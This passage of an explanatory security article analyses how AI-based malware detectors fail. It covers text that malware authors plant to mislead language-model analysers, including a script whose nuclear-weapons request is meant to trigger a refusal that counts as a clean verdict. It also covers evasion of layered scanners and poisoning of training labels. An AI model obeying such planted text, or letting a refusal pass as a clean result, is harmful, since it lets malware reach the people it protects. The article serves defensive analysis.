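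CAIRN first records that AI-related text is present, then looks for combinations that suggest malicious use, and names a malware family only when it finds that family's confirmed traits. This caution is sensible because some harmless software also contains text for AI systems, such as instructions for coding assistants. Cloudflare also warns against flagging legitimate AI applications because of their documentation.

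Adding text to mislead an AI analysis tool could leave an attacker worse off if the defender also searches for such text. Suppose a model catches 90% of an attacker's malware, and adding text overturns 35% of those verdicts. The share of malware that gets through rises from 10% to 41.5%. Now suppose the defender's search is equally likely to find the text whether or not it fooled the model. If the search finds more than about 76% of the texts, less malware gets through than if the attacker had added none.

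Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it must always be in plain, readable form. This is true of what the model reads, but not necessarily of the original file. An analysis system that unpacks or decrypts a program may uncover text that a search of the packed file could not have found, so the defender has to search again each time new text is about to reach the model. Attackers can also reword their text, so searching for known phrases would catch copies of the FRUITSHELL comment more reliably than newly worded text.

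A defender who uses both measures has to search for the text before removing the comments, since removing them first would destroy the evidence.

### Keeping older methods beside the model

Comments do not affect what a program does in a sandbox. Unit 42 reports that sandbox runs, behaviour monitoring and checks for unusual signatures or packed contents caught the AI-related malware that reached its customers, without any new method. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some of these methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Both companies sell the kind of layered product they recommend, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting them, because UAC-0099's script still has to download MATCHBOIL when it runs, whatever its comment contains.

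Older evasion methods also have weaknesses. Skynet contains several checks for virtual machines, which analysts often use as sandboxes, and is designed to stop if it finds one. But a language model that reads the program's code may recognise these checks as suspicious.

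## What a missed detection does to the systems that depend on it

Most of the studies described so far count an attack as successful once a detector labels harmful code safe. The damage comes later and depends on how people use the detector's verdict. Antivirus products use verdicts to block files, software teams use them to decide which code to accept, and security analysts use them to decide what to look at first. Researchers and companies also collect verdicts as labels for training other detectors.

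### Four uses of a verdict

When an antivirus product wrongly clears a malicious file, the malware can run on the customer's machine. Other protections may still stop it, for instance by detecting that it has started to encrypt documents. Once the vendor learns of the mistake, an update can block the file for every customer, but it can't recover passwords that the malware has already stolen.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers about 3.2 million files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. These files include 6,315 malicious ones that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned those 6,315 again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

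A wrong verdict on source code can last much longer. Suppose a check clears a flawed function in a shared library, and the next release includes it. If 200 programs use the library directly, and 20 different programs build on each of those, 4,200 programs now contain the flaw. Attackers can't exploit it in the programs that never call the function or never pass it data from outside. A check that examines only a team's own changes won't find a flaw that came in with a library. After someone repairs the library, the developers of these programs still have to adopt the new release, and their users have to install the updated programs. The malicious code in xz Utils was serious partly because many Linux systems include that tool.

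Analysts often have more alerts than they can read. If a team receives 5,000 a day and has time for 200, a model may rank them by how suspicious they look. An attacker can then avoid review by keeping an alert outside the top 200, even if the model doesn't classify the code as safe.

A detector can also send only its doubtful cases to people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide published by NIST, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that does this. Among 4,600 doubtful cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector with simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. These attackers had only partly succeeded, since their pages still reached an analyst. The 4,600 cases would exclude any page the detector had confidently called legitimate, so the count doesn't show how many attacks succeeded completely.

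Attackers could also fill analysts' queue with false alarms, which would leave less time for examining real malware. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) adapted tools that disguise malware to make harmless programs look malicious. Across eight combinations of tool and target detector, between 16% and 98% of the altered harmless programs triggered a false alarm, while between 36% and 93% of the altered malware evaded detection.

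### Layers that share their mistakes

The usual advice is to put a second scanner behind the first. How much this helps depends on how often the second scanner misses files that the first has already missed:

```
joint miss rate = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

ordinary malware, independent errors:   0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
malware altered to fool the first:      1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50
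```

If two scanners each miss 5% of ordinary malware and their misses are independent, 0.25% gets past both. If an attacker always fools the first scanner, and half of the resulting variants also fool the second, the joint miss rate is 50%, or 200 times as high, although neither scanner has changed. An attacker who can try several variants may do better still.

The one-half is only an illustration, and the real share varies widely. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several tools that alter Windows malware. One of them, AMG, evaded its target, EMBER, 54% of the time, but evaded commercial antivirus products only 2.3% of the time on average. EMBER is a decision-tree detector that researchers often use for comparison. Another tool, MalwareTotal, evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time, according to its developers.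 A second scanner therefore helps a lot against an attacker who has prepared only for the first, but possibly very little against one who can test files on both.

Scanners also share mistakes for commercial reasons. *ClarAVy* (2025), which describes a tool for combining antivirus verdicts, lists three main causes of correlated results: vendors license their detection engines to each other, one company may own several products, and some products copy the results of others. The tool therefore counts matching verdicts from related products as a single vote. *MalDICT* (2023) identifies 11 products in its data that use the BitDefender engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology, so a company that buys two of them does not get two fully independent verdicts.

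However, the correlation is far from complete. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises earlier measurements. One study of 734,000 programs and about 80 engines found some highly correlated groups but no overall consensus. Another, which scanned 14,000 malware samples daily for more than a year, identified five groups of engines that tended to change their verdicts at similar times and concluded that copying was widespread.

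Even products with no business connection can fail together, because new malware is hard for all of them to detect. If each of 70 products missed half of all new malware independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given file would be about one in 10^21. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that every product missed, which rules out independent errors for any reasonable estimate of how often the products miss malware. The count doesn't give a miss rate, because they gathered as many of these files as they could while limiting the number of ordinary ones.

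Layering scanners also adds false alarms. If a company blocks a file whenever any scanner flags it, two scanners that each raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files will together raise them on up to 0.2%. With 70 such scanners, the false alarm rate could reach 7%.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a small rise in the false alarm rate creates a lot of work.

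Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases false alarms from about 1,000 to about 10,000. To estimate the gain in detection, the table uses the rates Košťál and Jureček quote for the original EMBER detector, about 93% and 98% respectively.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Malicious files caught | Share of alarms that are real |
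|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 930 | 48% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 982 | 9% |

The company catches 52 more malicious files but also gets about 9,000 more false alarms, or roughly 170 for each extra file caught. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, that adds 1,500 hours of work. Analysts who find that ten alarms out of eleven are false may also start to dismiss the real ones.

The additional detections may not include the malware that is hardest to detect. A newer detector trained on the EMBER2024 data caught 94% of ordinary test malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, but did substantially worse on the files that all of VirusTotal's products had missed at first. A stricter threshold also does little against an attack that changes the score as drastically as Skylight's did.

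The best threshold depends on how the operator uses the verdict. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but an antivirus product that blocks a harmless program may stop a customer's business. One detector can serve both purposes if it blocks files with very high scores and sends those with moderate scores to a sandbox. Code reviewers based on language models often raise too many false alarms even before anyone makes them stricter, and several flag a large share of safe functions.

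### How wrong verdicts become training data

Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so people who build malware datasets usually take their labels from existing antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled EMBER2024 as follows:

1. Each day, they identified files that people had just submitted to VirusTotal for the first time, and retrieved the products' verdicts within 24 hours.
2. At least 90 days after the first submission, they retrieved the verdicts again. They made sure that VirusTotal had scanned every apparently benign file again at least 30 days after its first submission.
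3. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the rest.

If a malicious file still evades every product at the second scan, it enters the dataset as benign. A detector trained on that dataset then learns to treat files with these traits as benign. If the detector's verdicts help label the next dataset, the mistake can spread further. When vendors copy one another's results, a wrong verdict from a leading product may also become several.

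The delay before labelling prevents many such errors. If Joyce and colleagues had used the first day's verdicts, the same rule would have labelled all 6,315 initially undetected files benign. But nobody knows how many malicious files passed both scans, because no product flagged them.

An attacker who deliberately exploits this process is poisoning the training data, or corrupting what a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can submit files to platforms that share information about malware, but that antivirus products or other outside methods determine the labels. An attacker who can evade those products therefore has indirect control over the labels too. Their guide cites an incident in which someone submitted many similar versions of a ransomware program through a popular sharing platform, causing VirusTotal to misclassify that family. It also notes that poisoning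 is generally difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

Kozák and Jureček measured how altered files affect a detector trained on them. They trained a decision-tree model on 30,000 files, half malicious and half benign, with a contamination rate of 10%, and tested it on 200,000 files from EMBER. The table shows the share of malware it caught at a false alarm rate of 1%.

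| Altered files in the training data | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Harmless programs made to look malicious | 83.88% |
| Malware made to look harmless | 86.07% |
| Both | 86.43% |

The altered harmless programs did the most damage, though only by about two points, probably because they train the model to associate some traits of malware with benign software. The altered malware seems to have kept its correct label, since it replaced genuine malware in the training set. That amounts to adversarial training, which is normally a defence, and would explain why these files did less harm.

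In another test, Kozák and Jureček used one tool at a time and at most 2,000 training files. The model caught only 62.44% of malware before poisoning and between about 60% and 64% afterwards, so poisoning had no clear effect. Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that this weak starting point makes the comparison difficult. They also poisoned only one kind of model, and many of the altered files had been designed to fool a different one, MalConv.

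A wrong label makes a much larger difference. In a 2026 study, Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as benign to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The tools used to alter malware probably leave similar traits in every file, and the detector had learned to treat those traits as signs that a file was benign. With the correct label, the same files could have strengthened the detector.

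Doing this to a large public dataset would take more work. The EMBER2024 training set has 2,626,000 files, so 0.5% would be about 13,000, or 250 for each of the 52 weeks it covers. They would all have to pass the later scan without any product flagging them. Joyce and colleagues also randomly sampled each week's files and discarded near-duplicates, so an attacker would need to submit many more than 13,000, all noticeably different from one another. A company that trains on a smaller collection or labels files on the first day would be an easier target.

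Vassilev and colleagues recommend cleaning the training data and recording where it came from. One method leaves out a sample if adding it makes the model less accurate. Developers can also watch for an unexpected fall in accuracy, which usually reveals poisoning that harms the model's overall performance. These checks are weaker against poisoning that affects only one kind of malware, and they need a test set with reliable labels. If the same fooled scanners also label the test set, a poisoned detector will appear accurate.

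### When a detector gives no verdict

A detector can also fail to give any answer. A language model may refuse to read a file, a sandbox may run out of time, and an antivirus engine may be unable to open an archive. Software that checks only whether the detector reported malware will treat all these failures as clean results. UAC-0099 put a request about nuclear weapons into its script, apparently hoping that a language model would refuse to read the script and that it would then be treated as clean.

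A verdict on part of a file is a less obvious case. If a model reads the first 2 MB of a 6 MB script and finds nothing, two-thirds of the script is still unchecked. The system should record how much the model read and pass the rest to another tool. Gmail's misrouted PDF is a similar problem, because a scan by the wrong tool can still finish normally.

When a detector returns no verdict, the system can let the file through (failing open) or hold it until something else has checked it (failing closed). In a hypothetical case with the same 1,000,000 files, the detector catches 95% of the malicious files it can read. Attackers make it fail on 80% of their files, and it fails by accident on 0.5% of the harmless ones.

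| Files | System lets unread files through | System holds unread files |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious | 810 get through | 10 get through and 800 wait |
| 999,000 harmless | None wait | About 5,000 wait |

Letting through files that the detector can't read makes an otherwise good detector almost useless, because attackers can deliberately make it fail. Holding those files delays 5,000 harmless ones, and a person or another tool has to check what is held. An attacker could also overwhelm that second check by submitting large numbers of unreadable files. Limiting how many files each sender can submit would help, as would automatically trying a second tool.

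The right policy depends on how much harm a delay would do. A proposed code change can usually wait a day, so there is little reason for a code check to accept changes it couldn't assess. An email service can deliver a message and hold only the attachment. An antivirus product on a hospital's computers may have to let a program run and watch its behaviour, because blocking it could interrupt treatment. In an analyst's queue, a file the detector couldn't assess belongs near the top. For training data, leaving such a file out is safest, as Joyce and colleagues did with files they could not clearly label.

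### Who has to fix an evadable detector

Customers can expect a public warning and a patch if evasion exploits a vulnerability in a security product, but they may get neither if it only reflects a known limit of detection. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has treated two cases differently.

In a 2019 note, CERT/CC reported that Cylance's product had flaws that let attackers disguise malware, and CISA passed the warning on to users in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). CERT/CC also considered the problem an example of a general weakness in machine learning and wrote that "we do not expect an easy solution". It therefore advised customers to add checks elsewhere, such as on their mail servers. It also advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with publicly available attack tools.

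On 9 March 2026, CERT/CC published a note about ZIP archives with malformed headers that misdescribe the contents. Antivirus products that relied on the headers could fail to unpack the archive and miss any malware inside. SC Media reported that CERT/CC at first advised vendors to check an archive's contents instead of relying on its headers. Of the 29 vendors listed in the note, only Cisco provided a statement. It confirmed that its ClamAV scanner could not read such archives, but called the report a "hardening suggestion" that it would consider for future releases.

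By 24 March, CERT/CC had withdrawn the finding. Its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) explains that CERT/CC had wrongly believed the standard tools in Windows and Linux could open these files. Further tests showed that they could not, so an attacker would also need a special program on the victim's computer to recover the malware. CERT/CC now calls the technique an obfuscation method that "does not meaningfully violate any implicit or explicit security boundaries", but still suggests that vendors consider alerting customers to malformed archives.

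CERT/CC's *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004) reported a similar problem as a vulnerability, also in products that trusted incorrect headers. The 2026 note acknowledges the similarity but points out that the newer technique requires special unpacking software.

This distinction also fits the Cylance case, where the altered malware ran without help. The distinction is reasonable because the unpacking program is another file that antivirus software could catch. But it concerns what else an attacker needs, not whether the scanner's verdict was right. A company that relies on its mail server to keep malware out would still want to know that the server can't read certain archives. UAC-0099's script would likewise exploit a vulnerability in any scanner that cleared it after a refusal, since the script runs normally.

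The NIST guide, whose official number is AI 100-2, does not settle who is responsible. It is voluntary, and it makes no recommendation on how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up relatively well:

- adversarial training
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, as RS-Del does
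- formal verification, which proves mathematically that certain changes can't alter a model's output

All three require extra computation and usually make the model less accurate, and formal verification doesn't yet work well on large models. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own new defences and report accuracy and robustness together. They consider testing worthwhile because it can make an attack too difficult for some attackers, but it can't show that no attack will work. Organisations that rely on a model for important decisions may therefore need other protections as well. For language models that read untrusted text, the guide suggests assuming that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and limiting what each model is allowed to do.

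Under this guidance, the organisation using a detector has to decide how many misses it can tolerate. It controls the threshold, the other layers of defence and what happens when the detector returns no verdict, but it usually can't retrain the model or test it with full knowledge of its parameters. Only the vendor can do that, and neither CERT/CC's notes nor the NIST guide requires the vendor to publish the test results.
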